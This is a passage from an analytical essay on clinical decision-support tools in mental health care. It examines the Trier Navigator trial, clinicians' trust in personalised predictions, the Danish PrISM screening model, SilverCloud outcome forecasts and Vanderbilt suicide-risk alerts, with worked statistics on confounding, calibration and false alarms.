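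Suppose the expected score at session 10 is 1.8 and the boundary is 2.2. A patient who scores 2.4 triggers a warning, but one who scores 2.0 does not, even though that is worse than expected. To help the therapist find the reason for poor progress, patients answer further questions every five sessions about suicidality, motivation, the relationship with the therapist, life events and social support, and control of emotions. An orange signal marks a problem area, and clicking on it opens worksheets and videos.

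A green signal indicates that all is well, which can lead to omission errors. A therapist who has learned to wait for a warning may not check for problems the system has missed.

### The Trier trial

*Prospective Evaluation of a Clinical Decision Support System in Psychological Therapy* (Lutz, Deisenhofer and colleagues, 2022) tested both functions. The trial randomised 538 therapist-patient pairs, 335 to use the Navigator and 203 to treatment as usual. The same therapists treated patients in both groups, so differences in therapists' skill could not explain the results. But therapists could apply what they learned from the Navigator to patients in the comparison group, as clinicians could in the PETRUSHKA trial.

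Patients whose therapists followed the recommended strategy showed more early improvement, by about 0.3 standard deviations (Lutz, Rubel and colleagues, 2022, *Continuous outcome measurement in modern data-informed psychotherapies*). If we picked one patient from each group at random, the one who received the recommended strategy would have improved more about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 if the strategy made no difference.

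Feedback during treatment had no significant effect on average, but the warnings may still be useful. Across more than 40 randomised trials of similar feedback systems, the average benefit is about 0.15 standard deviations, and it is somewhat larger for patients at risk of treatment failure. By a rough calculation, a trial with groups of 335 and 203 patients can estimate such a difference only to within about 0.17 standard deviations either way, so it could easily miss a typical benefit. In a British trial with 2,233 patients, 8% more patients reliably improved when their therapists received feedback.

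The Trier trial's abstract and the group's two later accounts do not report how often therapists followed the recommended strategy, either overall or separately for good and bad recommendations.

### Did following the advice help?

The researchers randomised access to the Navigator, but therapists decided for themselves whether to follow it, so the patients whose therapists followed the advice may have differed from the others at the start. For example, a therapist who planned to begin with problem-solving may have to abandon the plan when a patient arrives in crisis or keeps missing sessions, and that patient would probably have improved less with any strategy.

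An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that 50 patients are easy to treat and improve by 1.0 standard deviations, while 50 are in crisis and improve by 0.4, whatever the therapist does. Therapists follow the advice with 80% of the easy patients and 30% of those in crisis:

| | Easy to treat | In crisis | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice followed | 40 patients | 15 patients | 0.84 |
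| Advice not followed | 10 patients | 35 patients | 0.53 |

The patients whose therapists followed the advice did better by 0.3, the same difference as in the trial, although the advice had no effect. Therapists who follow recommendations may also be more conscientious in general, or may already have preferred the recommended strategy.

A fairer analysis would compare all patients in the group with access, whether or not the therapist followed the advice, with all patients in the group without it. But this would be a weak test of the strategy. If therapists would have chosen the recommended strategy for 40% of patients anyway, and the Navigator raised this to 60%, it would change treatment for only one patient in five. Even if the right strategy improved outcomes by 0.3, the average benefit of access would be 0.06, far too small for a trial of this size to detect. To settle the question,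 researchers would have to randomly assign patients to the recommended strategy or a different one.

### Therapists' attitudes

Therapists' attitude to the feedback and their confidence in using it predicted how well their patients did. The strength of the link between feedback and outcomes also depended on how useful therapists found the feedback. Lutz and colleagues conclude that such systems help only when a clinic introduces them well, and they treat using feedback as a skill therapists should learn.

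It is plausible that therapists' attitudes to feedback affect how well their patients do, since feedback cannot help a patient if the therapist never looks at it. But the cause could also run the other way, because therapists whose patients are improving have good reason to like feedback that shows it. Good therapists may also be more open to feedback. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by improving the attitudes of a random half of the therapists, for example through training.

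Therapists' attitudes at Trier seem to have changed as they used the Navigator. In *A glimpse in the future of psychotherapy*, an interview from about 2020, Lutz recalled that therapists had at first worried about their relationships with patients, but that some later did not want to join a control group because they would have had to stop using the system. This is the developer's account of trainees at his own clinic, who had to take a course on the Navigator before seeing patients. Still, it suggests that clinicians do not inevitably distrust personalised advice.

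### Does personalisation or automation cause distrust?

Personalisation is the degree to which advice depends on the individual patient's data, and automation is the degree to which software acts without the clinician. A system can have a lot of one and little of the other. The Navigator is highly personalised but leaves every decision to the therapist. A rule that sent everyone above a certain depression score to group therapy would be highly automated but hardly personalised.

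*Clinicians’ Attitudes and Perceptions on the Adoption of AI* (Hudson, Phan and Randall, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of mental health clinicians and found that they generally welcomed AI as a supplement to their own judgement, but were more cautious when it seemed to act autonomously, replace human care or influence high-risk decisions. These features often occur together. A chatbot that responds to a suicidal patient is more autonomous than software that drafts notes, but its mistakes are also far more dangerous, so a clinician who is wary of it may fear those mistakes without objecting to automation itself.

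All 35 studies used surveys, interviews or focus groups. The review describes no experiment that varied the degree of personalisation or automation while keeping the advice equally accurate. The claim that personalisation or automation causes distrust is therefore based on what clinicians say about tools that many of them have never used.

The closest experiment is Kleinerman and colleagues' comparison of weights set by physicians and by experts, which was too small to be conclusive. A proper test would give therapists the same recommendations, some right and some wrong, with the same stated accuracy. It would tell one group that the advice came from a guideline and another that it came from the patient's own data. Some therapists would have to approve each recommendation, while for others it would take effect unless they objected.

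Without such a test, it helps to separate four things that clinicians may dislike about personalised or automated tools: advice they cannot check against a guideline, intrusive data, a loss of professional discretion, and harm to their relationship with the patient. Each would call for a different change to the tool.

### Advice that no guideline can confirm

A doctor can check a recommended antidepressant against a guideline. But psychotherapy guidelines usually match a treatment to a diagnosis, so they offer therapists little help in judging a recommendation that a particular patient begin with motivational work because similar patients did well with it.

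Clinicians seem to value being able to check a tool's result against what they already trust. Rai, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools*, interviewed 80 people, including 20 clinicians, about tools that infer behaviour and symptoms from sensor data. Eight of the clinicians said they would trust a result more if it agreed with other sources they trusted, such as standard diagnostic criteria or respected colleagues. Six wanted it to fit their own beliefs and experience. One would accept established criteria but would want to know why a new system set its cutoff at 15 rather than 20.

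*Weighing Costs and Benefits of Delay* (McKenna, Chong and colleagues) describes how Australian clinicians reacted to a prototype that estimated whether a young person had mild, moderate or complex needs. In the example they saw, the prototype estimated that the patient probably had either mild or complex needs, with no chance of moderate ones. Several clinicians thought this was an error. The result was unusual but possible, because a patient's answers can fit two very different groups of earlier patients without fitting the group in between.

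Rai and colleagues think that comparing an unproven tool's advice with existing beliefs is a useful check, but also a source of confirmation bias. A therapist with this bias would gain little from the Navigator, because they would abandon surprising advice, as the primary care clinicians did with advice about antidepressants.

Clinicians want individual recommendations as well as standard advice. *Healthcare Professionals’ perspectives on AI-driven decision support in young adult mental health* (Auf, Nygren and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with Swedish psychologists, nurses and social workers who treat young adults outside specialist psychiatry. The interviewees wanted these recommendations particularly for patients with several conditions. One psychologist hoped that AI could use a patient's sleep diary to help choose between restricting time in bed, relaxation exercises and other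 methods. More personalisation would make a tool more attractive to such clinicians, provided they could see where the advice came from.

### Phone sensors and facial analysis

Some tools infer a patient's mental state from data the patient never deliberately reports. *Ethical considerations for integrating multimodal computer perception and neurotechnology* lists location, facial movements, the sound of the voice, heart rate, physical movement and social media use among the sources. A phone might record that someone has stopped leaving the house, and software might interpret this as a sign of relapse.

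Privacy is an obvious objection. *Stakeholder Perspectives on Humanistic Implementation of Computer Perception in Health Care* (2026) reports it among the concerns from interviews with 102 patients, carers, clinicians, developers and scholars. The study had the same numbers of patients, carers and clinicians as Rai and colleagues' study, so the two may share many interviews and should not count as independent evidence.

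Clinicians also doubt what the data mean. The 11 psychiatrists and one psychologist interviewed for *Understanding Mental Health Clinicians’ Perceptions and Concerns* saw sensor data as objective information about behaviour, but not necessarily about mental health. One clinician in Rai and colleagues' study described a patient who feels they sleep badly although a device records nine hours of sleep. This is a reason to doubt inferences from sleep to mental health, even if the patient does not object to the device.

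The psychiatrists also worried that relying on sensors would give patients fewer opportunities to reflect on how they feel. Filling in a questionnaire can be part of treatment because patients have to notice and describe their own state, and they would lose that benefit if a sensor replaced the questionnaire.

Patients may find sensors less intrusive than clinicians fear. In *Subjective Perceptions of Digital Phenotyping Measures of Negative Symptoms*, people at high risk of psychosis and their relatives were on average only slightly concerned about such monitoring. Speech detection worried them most, largely because they thought the phone would record their conversations. Most of the worry faded once the interviewers explained that it only detected whether someone was speaking. But these people had agreed to take part in research on the subject, and others may be more suspicious.

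A tool can seem intrusive even without sensors. The prototypes in McKenna and colleagues' study used questionnaires and clinical information, yet one clinician said the tool felt "really intrusive in the person's life". The Navigator also asks patients about suicidal thoughts and relationships, but they know what information they are giving and can discuss the results with their therapist.

### Professional discretion

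In McKenna and colleagues' survey of 57 clinicians, more than 80% rated it important that AI add to their work instead of automating it. However, they tended to rate every item on the list as important, and even more of them gave that rating to research evidence and data security. While 58% agreed that AI would be useful in clinical decisions, 93% disagreed that it would fully replace clinicians.

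Most of the 15 clinicians interviewed said they would trust their own judgement if they disagreed with the tool. Three supervisors instead saw disagreement as a reason to reassess the patient, which they thought could help less experienced staff notice their own biases. Reassessing is closer to appropriate reliance than deciding in advance whether the clinician or the tool is right.

The Swedish professionals interviewed by Auf and colleagues also feared losing autonomy, and one asked who would be to blame if a patient took their own life after receiving AI-based advice. An Australian clinician imagined a coroner asking why he had not made a referral when the tool had recommended one. Patients may reinforce this fear, since most respondents in *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care* held the professional responsible for errors in treatment involving AI. Worry about blame could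 therefore lead a clinician to follow advice they distrust, so distrust and over-reliance can occur in the same decision.

In the pilot study *The development and evaluation of a computerized decision aid*, clinicians did not feel that TREAT, the Dutch tool that gives personalised advice in psychosis services, reduced their professional autonomy or controlled their behaviour. This may be because its suggestions come from familiar guidelines, or because it seldom changes a decision.

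### The relationship with the patient

Concern about the therapeutic relationship recurs throughout the studies that Hudson and colleagues reviewed, especially among mental health nurses. In *Healthcare Professionals' Views on the Use of Passive Sensing and Machine Learning*, clinicians worried that patients would feel abandoned if devices took over part of a clinician's role, but also thought the technology could give patients more control. A nurse in the Swedish study argued that people gain trust and confidence through human contact and may not gain them the same way from a computer.

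It is less clear that fear of losing the human side of care determines whether clinicians trust a tool's output. Rai and colleagues conclude that agreement with existing knowledge mattered more in their interviews. Only five of their 20 clinicians said that their trust depended on a tool supporting their judgement instead of replacing it. A clinician can trust a tool's predictions and still object to using it in therapy sessions.

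Some clinicians expect AI to help the relationship by taking over paperwork and leaving more time for patients. There is also some indirect evidence that systems like the Navigator do not seriously damage the relationship. In the meta-analyses that Lutz and colleagues cite, patients were slightly less likely to drop out of therapy when their therapists received feedback. But these patients had filled in questionnaires about themselves, and they might react differently to software that analysed their faces.

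## Showing reasons and uncertainty at a Danish internet clinic

Therapists can rarely check a model's individual recommendations against a guideline, so some developers display the model's reasons and uncertainty. Researchers tried this at the Internet Psychiatry Clinic in the Region of Southern Denmark, which offers free online CBT to adults nationwide. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed five of the clinic's nine screening psychologists while the psychologists used the tool on invented patients.

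People apply to the clinic themselves and fill in questionnaires. A psychologist screens each application, interviews the suitable applicants and chooses one of four treatment programmes: for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or specific phobia (fear of a particular thing, such as heights). The tool, PrISM, predicts that choice before the interview.

### A model of the clinic's own decisions

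PrISM first combines the answers to each questionnaire into a score. It then uses these scores and background facts, such as earlier diagnoses and the treatment the person applied for, to calculate a probability for each programme.

Kelly, Jensen and colleagues (2025) trained the model in *An Interpretable Model With Probabilistic Integrated Scoring for Mental Health Treatment Prediction* on 801 of the clinic's patients and tested it on 267 others. It picked the same programme as the psychologists for 207 of the 267 (78%). Agreement was highest for specific phobia (21 of 24) and lowest for social phobia (45 of 64). When the model disagreed with the psychologists on social phobia, it most often chose depression.

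A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from the psychologists' choice. The psychologists had more information than the model, including the interview and the applicant's written account, so they were probably right more often. But the test did not measure which programme would have helped each patient most. If the psychologists tend to miss panic disorder in people who are also depressed, PrISM has learned the same error.

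The four probabilities always add up to 100%, with no fifth option for people the clinic should turn away. Someone too ill for online treatment could still get a prediction of 95% for depression. That would make depression the best match among the four programmes, but it would not mean the clinic should accept the person.

### A confident 70% and an uncertain 70%

To estimate uncertainty, the software makes each prediction 100 times, randomly switching off about 5% of the model's connections each time. The screen displays the 100 results for each programme as a violin plot, which is thicker where more results fall. The plot's position along the scale shows the probability, which the researchers call confidence, and its spread shows the uncertainty.

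Suppose Maria applies to the clinic with low mood and sudden attacks of fear. In one version of her case, the results for depression range from 66% to 74%, and those for panic disorder from 15% to 22%. In another, the results for depression also average 70% but range from 40% to 90%, while those for panic disorder range from 5% to 55%.

A screen that showed only the average would look the same in both cases. With violin plots, the screener can see that depression and panic disorder overlap in the second version, and may reread the application or discuss it with colleagues.

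A narrow plot means only that small random changes to the model hardly alter its answer. If the model's probabilities are accurate, three in ten applicants with a narrow plot at 70% for depression still belong in another programme. The plot can also be narrow when the model lacks an important fact. Maria may have written that the attacks came first and the low mood followed, but PrISM does not use free text, so its prediction could be wrong despite the narrow plot.

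The published test results cover only how well PrISM classifies patients. Researchers could use the test patients they already have to check whether the model is wrong more often when its plots are wide. Kelly and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the uncertainty rises, as it should, for patients unlike those in the training data.

The psychologists often mixed up the words "confidence" and "uncertainty" but read the plots correctly. One thought 70% would be enough if the uncertainty was low, and wanted the team to review any case where the shapes overlapped too much.

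For everyday use, the researchers are considering a simpler traffic light based on conformal prediction, a method that produces a set of plausible answers and guarantees how often the set includes the right one. The light would be green if the set contained one programme, amber if it contained several, and red if it was empty. This would save time, but screeners might stop checking when they see a green light, as therapists might with the Trier Navigator.

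### Familiar scores and visible reasons

Below the violin plots, two bar charts rank the features that count for and against a programme. The user can see these charts for any of the four programmes, not just the most probable one. In an example from the design study, a patient had high scores for both panic and depression, and the model ranked panic disorder first, with a good deal of overlap between the plots. The panic score counted most towards panic disorder. For depression, the depression score counted in favour and the panic score against. A screener could see from this why depression was a serious alternative, although the clinic had chosen panic disorder.

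These charts have an advantage over the post-hoc explanations that misled optometrists in Gomez and colleagues' experiment, because they use the same weights as the prediction and so describe the calculation accurately. But other weights would also work. When Kelly and colleagues trained the model 30 times, the depression questionnaire was the strongest reason for choosing the depression programme in 21 runs, and an earlier diagnosis of depression was the strongest in the other nine. Screeners could therefore see a different main reason for a similar patient after a routine update.

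The scores in the charts resemble the questionnaire totals that psychologists use every day. To score the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire, a psychologist adds up seven answers, each worth 0 to 3 points. PrISM also produces one score per questionnaire, which the researchers call a pseudosum score, but it gives each question a weight learned from earlier patients. The screener sees these scores instead of a list of dozens of separate answers.

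The resemblance can also mislead. PrISM's anxiety score depends almost entirely on two of the seven questions, the ones about trouble relaxing and uncontrollable worry. Someone who gave the highest answer to the other five questions and zero to these two would total 15 out of 21 on the questionnaire, but the model's score would be close to zero. A third chart shows the individual answers, so a careful user might notice the discrepancy.

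Even the ordinary totals caused some confusion. The patient record showed them as bars on a common scale, although the social anxiety questionnaire goes up to 80 and the depression questionnaire only to 27. One psychologist warned that this could make social anxiety look much worse than depression when it was not.

### How the psychologists came to trust the tool

Each interview lasted up to an hour. The psychologists assessed a patient's record themselves, asked PrISM for a prediction and explored the reasons for it while thinking aloud. None had used AI in routine practice, but four of the five had tried generative AI privately, and they hoped the tool would save time and make screening more consistent.

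Kelly and colleagues describe how trust then developed in three stages, as psychologists made sense of the tool, weighed the risk, and decided when to rely on it. The case of Mark, who was afraid of bridges and heights, shows how the first stage could help. The psychologists found him hard to assess because his questionnaire totals were all low. PrISM recommended the programme for specific phobia, and the chart pointed to an answer in which he had reported a phobia. "Oh, didn't see that," one psychologist said. The explanation helped correct the oversight by leading the psychologist to a fact that could be checked in the record.

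When weighing the risk, the psychologists compared the prediction with their own view and considered what the model lacked. All five saw the lack of free text as a serious limitation. One said an applicant's scores could look like clear-cut depression while their own words made the application a clear rejection.

They would therefore let PrISM send clear cases straight to an interview, but not make a diagnosis. One psychologist would accept its use only if it took suicide risk into account, because the clinic cannot treat people at high risk. Another objected to any automatic rejection and was more comfortable with a tool that "confirms and does not reject".

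Limiting the tool to acceptances still leaves some risk to patients. An unsuitable applicant could spend an hour describing painful problems in an interview and then be rejected because of something already in the application.

The psychologists also wanted evidence that the model was valid. The researchers had given them no accuracy figures, so the psychologists based their trust on the display and on how often the tool agreed with them. The Danish leaflets about decision support gave no accuracy figures either.

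### Would they have noticed a wrong prediction?

The interviews leave this question open because the researchers did not measure errors. The psychologists trusted PrISM partly because the reasons it gave resembled a screener's and its answers matched their own. One psychologist whose trust had grown for this reason added, "who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well".

That doubt is justified because PrISM was trained on the clinic's decisions and uses the same questionnaires as its psychologists, so its output is likely to match their judgment even when both are wrong. Agreement with a colleague from another clinic, or with a later interview, would be better evidence.

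Maria's case shows why a sensible explanation may not help. Suppose panic attacks keep her at home, where she has become exhausted and miserable. Her depression score is high, so PrISM recommends the depression programme, and the chart gives the score as the main reason. The chart is accurate and the reasoning is what a psychologist would expect, but the programme is wrong for her. A patient who did need the depression programme could have almost the same chart.

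In the test, PrISM predicted depression for 95 patients, but the psychologists had chosen something else for 23 of them. The charts can help screeners find those 23 patients only if these patients' charts look different from the other 72. Otherwise the charts will make right and wrong predictions equally convincing. In the antidepressant experiment, a list of contributing features did not protect prescribers from wrong advice.

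Two observations from the interviews suggest how over-reliance could begin. One psychologist, undecided about a patient with both depression and social anxiety, adopted the model's answer. This may have been sensible, since the case was designed to be ambiguous. The same psychologist later disagreed with a prediction about a specific phobia but did not trust the model any less. A single disagreement is a poor reason to abandon a tool, but a clinician who explains away every disagreement will never learn when the tool fails. Kelly and colleagues warn that early agreement may encourage confirmation bias.

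A fairly simple experiment could directly test which display best helps screeners reject wrong predictions. Researchers could give screeners old applications, including some of the 60 on which PrISM and the clinic disagreed, and record their choices before and after they see the prediction. Some screeners would see only the probabilities, some would also see the violin plots, and some would see the reasons as well. Researchers would then compare these choices with the clinic's decision after the interview, which is an imperfect measure of the right answer.

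### What British therapy supporters wanted to see

Earlier design work with Microsoft researchers led to a much plainer display. For *Designing Human-Centered AI for Mental Health*, Thieme, Hanratty and colleagues worked with SilverCloud Health, which provides online CBT. Patients work through its programmes on their own. A supporter, usually a psychology graduate with some further training, reviews their progress every week or two and writes to them. Each review takes 10 to 15 minutes.

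The model used repeated questionnaire scores to predict whether a patient would reliably improve by the end of treatment. Reliable improvement meant a drop of at least six points on the PHQ-9, the depression questionnaire, or four on the GAD-7. With three or more sets of scores, the predictions were right about 87% of the time.

The developers adjusted it so that it would rarely predict improvement for someone who was not going to improve, because that patient might then miss out on extra help. Only 5% of such patients got a falsely hopeful prediction. In return, the model missed about a third of those who did improve on the PHQ-9. Together, the published figures imply that about a quarter of patients improved reliably, so 1,000 patients would divide roughly like this:

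| | Improved | Did not improve |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to improve | 165 | 38 |
| Predicted not to improve | 85 | 712 |

Nearly one in five hopeful predictions (38 of 203) would be wrong, far more than the 5% figure might suggest to a busy reader. About 80% of all predictions would be discouraging. Predicting failure for every patient would already be right 75% of the time, so 87% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds.

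In 13 design sessions, supporters at an NHS trust in Berkshire explained how they would use the predictions. An encouraging prediction would reassure them that treatment was on track. If the prediction was discouraging, they would phone the patient, look for obstacles, add sessions or raise the case with a supervisor, who might move the patient to more intensive treatment sooner. Some team leaders also thought the predictions could show which staff needed help.

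The supporters worried about over-reliance, especially among colleagues who were new or short of time. Some feared that patients with a good forecast would get less attention, which would make the 38 false reassurances the most dangerous predictions in the table. One supporter would trust an accurate model over their own intuition unless they had a really good reason not to.

They had a different worry about discouraging predictions. A supporter who had worked hard with a patient might give up after seeing "unlikely to improve". The patient might then fail to improve because of the prediction, and the model would look accurate in the record.

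Thieme and colleagues showed the supporters five mock-ups:

| Mock-up | Supporters' reactions |
|---|---|
| A wheel with a red "no", a green "yes" and a percentage | Quick to read, but one found the red "no" threatening; easy to mistake for a scale from getting worse to getting better |
| A table describing several outcomes in words | Too wordy, and "likely" was hard to tell from "very likely" |
| A small bar with an arrow and a short label | The favourite, because it was neutral and clear, though some wanted percentages |
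| A comparison with similar patients | Too complicated, and likely to encourage competition between supporters |
| Percentages for all of a supporter's patients on one dashboard | A useful overview for some, but others feared it would reflect badly on their work |

The design team developed the favourite version into a row of five boxes, coloured from grey to green and labelled from "very unlikely" to "very likely". They put it on the patient's page, beside the questionnaire scores, and moved the percentages to a drop-down menu. The software makes no prediction before the third questionnaire, or for patients whose scores are already below the clinical threshold. Patients below the threshold have little room to improve, so clinicians could learn little about their treatment from a discouraging forecast.

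### Plain displays in daily work

The five boxes show a 70% prediction the same way whether the model is confident or uncertain, and they come without a list of reasons. Thieme and colleagues did not show the most predictive features because supporters had no time to study them and might read too much into them. The Danish psychologists seem to value more detail, but they had up to an hour with a researcher beside them. One said that in real screening they would probably look only at the violin plots and click further if the case was not clear-cut. A psychologist who worked this way would not see the reasons when the model was confident but wrong.

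In *Incorporating a deep-learning client outcome prediction tool as feedback*, Hisler, Young and colleagues (2024) report a later randomised trial of SilverCloud's tool in the same NHS trust, with 51 therapists and their 2,394 patients. The therapists who saw the predictions found the tool acceptable, and their patients used the online programme more. Overall, however, these patients' symptoms improved no more than those of other patients.

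Patients with a discouraging first prediction were more likely to improve reliably on the PHQ-9 if their therapist could see it. This fits the therapists' reports that such predictions made them examine and discuss cases more closely, and is some evidence against the fear that they would give up on such patients. But the finding comes from a secondary analysis, there was no matching benefit for anxiety, and the company behind the platform took part in the research. *Study protocol for a triple-blind randomised controlled trial* (Bjurner, Hentati Isacsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned Swedish trial that may help settle the matter by testing a tool that warns online therapists when treatment is likely to fail.

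The British trial could also be used to study false reassurance. The software calculated predictions for both groups but showed therapists the predictions for only one. Researchers could therefore check whether patients with hopeful predictions did worse, or got less support, when their therapist saw the prediction.

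## Suicide-risk flags: a pop-up, a quiet icon and a monthly list

The Danish and British tools informed decisions that therapists were already making, but a suicide-risk flag often raises a concern the clinician was not thinking about. A model searches patients' records for signs of danger, and the flag prompts a clinician to stop and check. Even an accurate flag is useless if nobody notices it, so how it is delivered matters. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee compared a pop-up with a quiet icon, while the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) sends its hospitals a monthly list.

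### A pop-up and an icon in neurology clinics

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in clinics for movement disorders, neuromuscular disease and cognitive problems. Some of these illnesses, such as Huntington's disease, raise the risk of suicide, but the clinics did not ask every patient about it. Most of the 71 clinicians were neurologists or doctors in training, and only five were psychologists, so the results may not hold for mental health staff.

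When a patient checked in, the model used diagnoses, medicines, earlier visits and demographic data to estimate the chance of a suicide attempt within 30 days. If the estimate was 2% or more, the record system randomly assigned the visit to one of two ways of telling the clinician. In one group, an interruptive alert (a pop-up that the clinician must answer or dismiss) appeared along with an icon in the patient summary. In the other, only the icon appeared, with the words "elevated suicide risk score", and the clinician had to hover over it to see the same pop-up. In both groups, the clinician could choose whether to assess the patient, using the Columbia scale (a standard set of questions) or another method.

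Over six months, 596 of 7,732 visits (8%) reached the threshold.

| | Pop-up and icon (289 visits) | Icon only (307 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician chose to assess the patient | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Notes contain an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The paper gives an odds ratio of 17.7 for the first row and describes it as an 18-fold higher rate. That is a mistake, because odds are not rates. The odds are the number of visits in which clinicians chose to assess the patient, divided by the number in which they did not:

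- Pop-up: 121 ÷ 168 = 0.72
- Icon: 12 ÷ 295 = 0.041
- Odds ratio: 0.72 ÷ 0.041 ≈ 17.7

Clinicians decided to assess risk 41.9% of the time with the pop-up (121 of 289) and 3.9% of the time with the icon (12 of 307), about an 11-fold difference. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of rates only when the outcome is rare in both groups, and here it was common in the pop-up group. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is also wide, from 6.4 to 48.8, partly because clinicians in the icon group so rarely decided to assess anyone. Still, an 11-fold difference is very large for a change in how the screen presents the same information.

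### From a click to an assessment

The difference between the groups was smaller for documented assessments than for decisions to assess. In the pop-up group, only 63 of the 121 decisions to assess a patient (52%) led to an assessment in the notes, compared with 11 of 12 (92%) in the icon group. The few clinicians who hovered over an icon and acted on it had gone looking for the information, so they were probably more motivated than the average clinician who saw a pop-up. The higher rate is therefore not evidence that icons make clinicians more conscientious. It is fairer to compare all flagged visits, of which 22% in the pop-up group and 4% in the icon group led to a documented assessment. Pop-ups thus produced about six times as many assessments, or 18 more for every 100 flagged visits.

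Nobody knows what happened in the other 58 visits where the clinician chose an assessment in the pop-up. Some clinicians may have asked the questions without writing down the answers, or run out of time. Others may have clicked just to close the window. The trial's main outcome was the click, which is a weak measure of reliance if nearly half of the clicks had no matching assessment in the notes.

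The year before, without any flag, notes from the same clinics contained an assessment in 64 of 832 visits by patients with similar scores (8%), about twice the 4% counted with the icon. The trial probably left out assessments that clinicians made without using the tool, so the two rates probably measure different things. All 74 assessments counted in the trial followed a decision that a clinician had recorded in the tool. There were none in the remaining 463 visits, where we would expect about 36 at the previous year's rate. If we add assessments at that rate to those visits, the totals would be roughly 26% with the pop-up and 11% with the icon, which still puts the pop-up's rate at two to three times the icon's.

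### No recorded suicide attempts

The average predicted risk was 3.4% in the pop-up group and 3.3% in the icon group. If those predictions were accurate, about 19 of the 561 patients would have attempted suicide within 30 days. The researchers found no attempts and no recorded suicidal thoughts, psychiatric admissions or emergency visits for mental illness.

A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match what happens, so that about three in 100 patients with a score of 3% go on to attempt suicide. The scores here were much too high as forecasts of recorded attempts in these clinics. They implied about 19 attempts, but none were recorded. If the scores had been well calibrated, the probability of that result would have been less than one in 100 million. The result is compatible with a true rate of recorded attempts of up to about 0.5%, far below the predicted 3.4%.

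However, the researchers relied on diagnostic codes and medical records, which can miss an attempt that the patient never mentions or that another hospital treats. The records don't show any suicidal thoughts either, which is suspicious in a group of this size. In an earlier Vanderbilt study of mostly hospital and emergency department visits, 1.2% of visits were followed by a recorded diagnosis of suicidal thoughts within 30 days. That rate would have produced about seven cases here. The assessments may have prevented some attempts, but only 74 visits had a recorded assessment, so they can hardly account for the lack of attempts after the other visits.

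Flags from a poorly calibrated model can also still be useful. A model can overestimate everyone's risk and still rank patients correctly, and flagging patients above a threshold requires only a correct ranking. The trial recorded no events, so it could not test whether the ranking was correct.

The result also does not show that clinicians were right to dismiss the alert. Of the pop-ups, 168 did not lead to a decision to assess the patient. If the true risk was 0.5% or lower, we would expect fewer than one attempt among those patients, whatever the clinicians did. The flag recommended an assessment rather than predicting that a particular patient would attempt suicide, and that advice is good if the assessment would uncover a danger that someone could act on. The trial's outcomes did not include how many assessments uncovered such a danger, so we cannot calculate a rate of over-reliance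 or under-reliance for either group.

### Why most flags are false alarms

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who go on to have the outcome. For rare events it is low even when the model is good. Wilimitis, Turer and colleagues (2022), in *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning*, tested the Vanderbilt score on 120,398 visits, mainly to hospital wards, emergency departments and day surgery. A recorded suicide attempt followed within 30 days in 0.17% of them, or 170 in every 100,000. Their published rates imply these results for 100,000 visits:

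| Visits flagged | Followed by an attempt | False alarms | Attempts missed | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% (1,000) | 20 | 980 | 150 | 2.0% |
| Top 5% (5,000) | 29 | 4,971 | 141 | 0.6% |

Lowering the threshold from the top 1% to the top 5% would catch nine more attempts at the price of 4,000 more flags.

A better model would help less than one might expect. Let *b* be the share of visits followed by an attempt, *s* the sensitivity (the share of attempts that the model flags) and *c* the specificity (the share of other visits that it correctly leaves alone). The positive predictive value is then

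*bs* ÷ [*bs* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)].

Even a hypothetical model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would have a positive predictive value of only 1.5%. It would flag 153 of the 170 attempts, but also 9,983 of the 99,830 other visits.

Whether 2% is good enough depends on what the clinician is expected to do in response to the flag. If the clinician only has to ask a few questions, it may be well worth asking 50 patients to reach one who would otherwise attempt suicide. If the flag led straight to compulsory admission, 49 of those 50 patients would be detained unnecessarily. Calling such a flag "wrong" 98% of the time is therefore misleading.

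Asking patients directly also worked better than the score. The highest category on the Columbia scale caught 54% of attempts, and 3.8% of the patients in that category went on to attempt suicide. Combining the two worked best. In the 10% of visits with the highest predicted risk, Wilimitis and colleagues' combined models caught 78% to 80% of attempts, compared with 77% for a model based on the patients' answers alone and 29% for the score alone. The combined models also produced far fewer false alarms than the answers-only model, because that model gave many patients the same predicted risk. This supports using the score as a reason to ask, especially in clinics where nobody routinely does, rather than as a substitute for asking.

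### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to alerts after seeing too many, particularly when most are irrelevant. Suicide-risk flags are likely to cause it because attempts are rare, even among flagged patients. If each flagged patient has a 2% chance of attempting suicide, more than a third of clinicians could answer 50 flags without any of those patients making an attempt. Those clinicians could reasonably conclude from experience that the flags are worthless. Even a clinician who prevents an attempt will not know it, because a prevented attempt looks the same as a false alarm.

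The Vanderbilt trial provides little evidence about alert fatigue, because its 71 clinicians saw only 289 pop-ups over six months, or about four each. A 42% response to a new alert that appears about every six weeks may not last if the alert appears every day. Walsh and colleagues accept that fatigue counts against pop-ups, and cite a study in which clinicians preferred quiet displays but admitted that they might overlook them. They also point out that the model spared clinicians from screening the other 92% of patients. That is a fair point in favour of the threshold, though these clinics had not been screening every patient before.

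A hospital that uses an icon will annoy few people, but most of its warnings will go unanswered. A pop-up will lead to more assessments at first, but it may use up some of the attention that clinicians give to other alerts. *Implementing Machine Learning Models for Suicide Risk Prediction in Clinical Practice*, a focus-group study with hospital staff, lists the workload from such alerts among the open questions.

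### Distrust, haste or good judgement

The log records that a clinician dismissed an alert, but not why. Suppose a neurologist dismisses the pop-up for three patients in one afternoon. She dismisses the first because the last six flagged patients were fine and she no longer believes the model. She dismisses the second because the clinic is running 40 minutes late, and the third because a psychiatrist asked that patient about suicide the day before and wrote a full assessment. Only the first dismissal shows distrust, and the third is probably reasonable.

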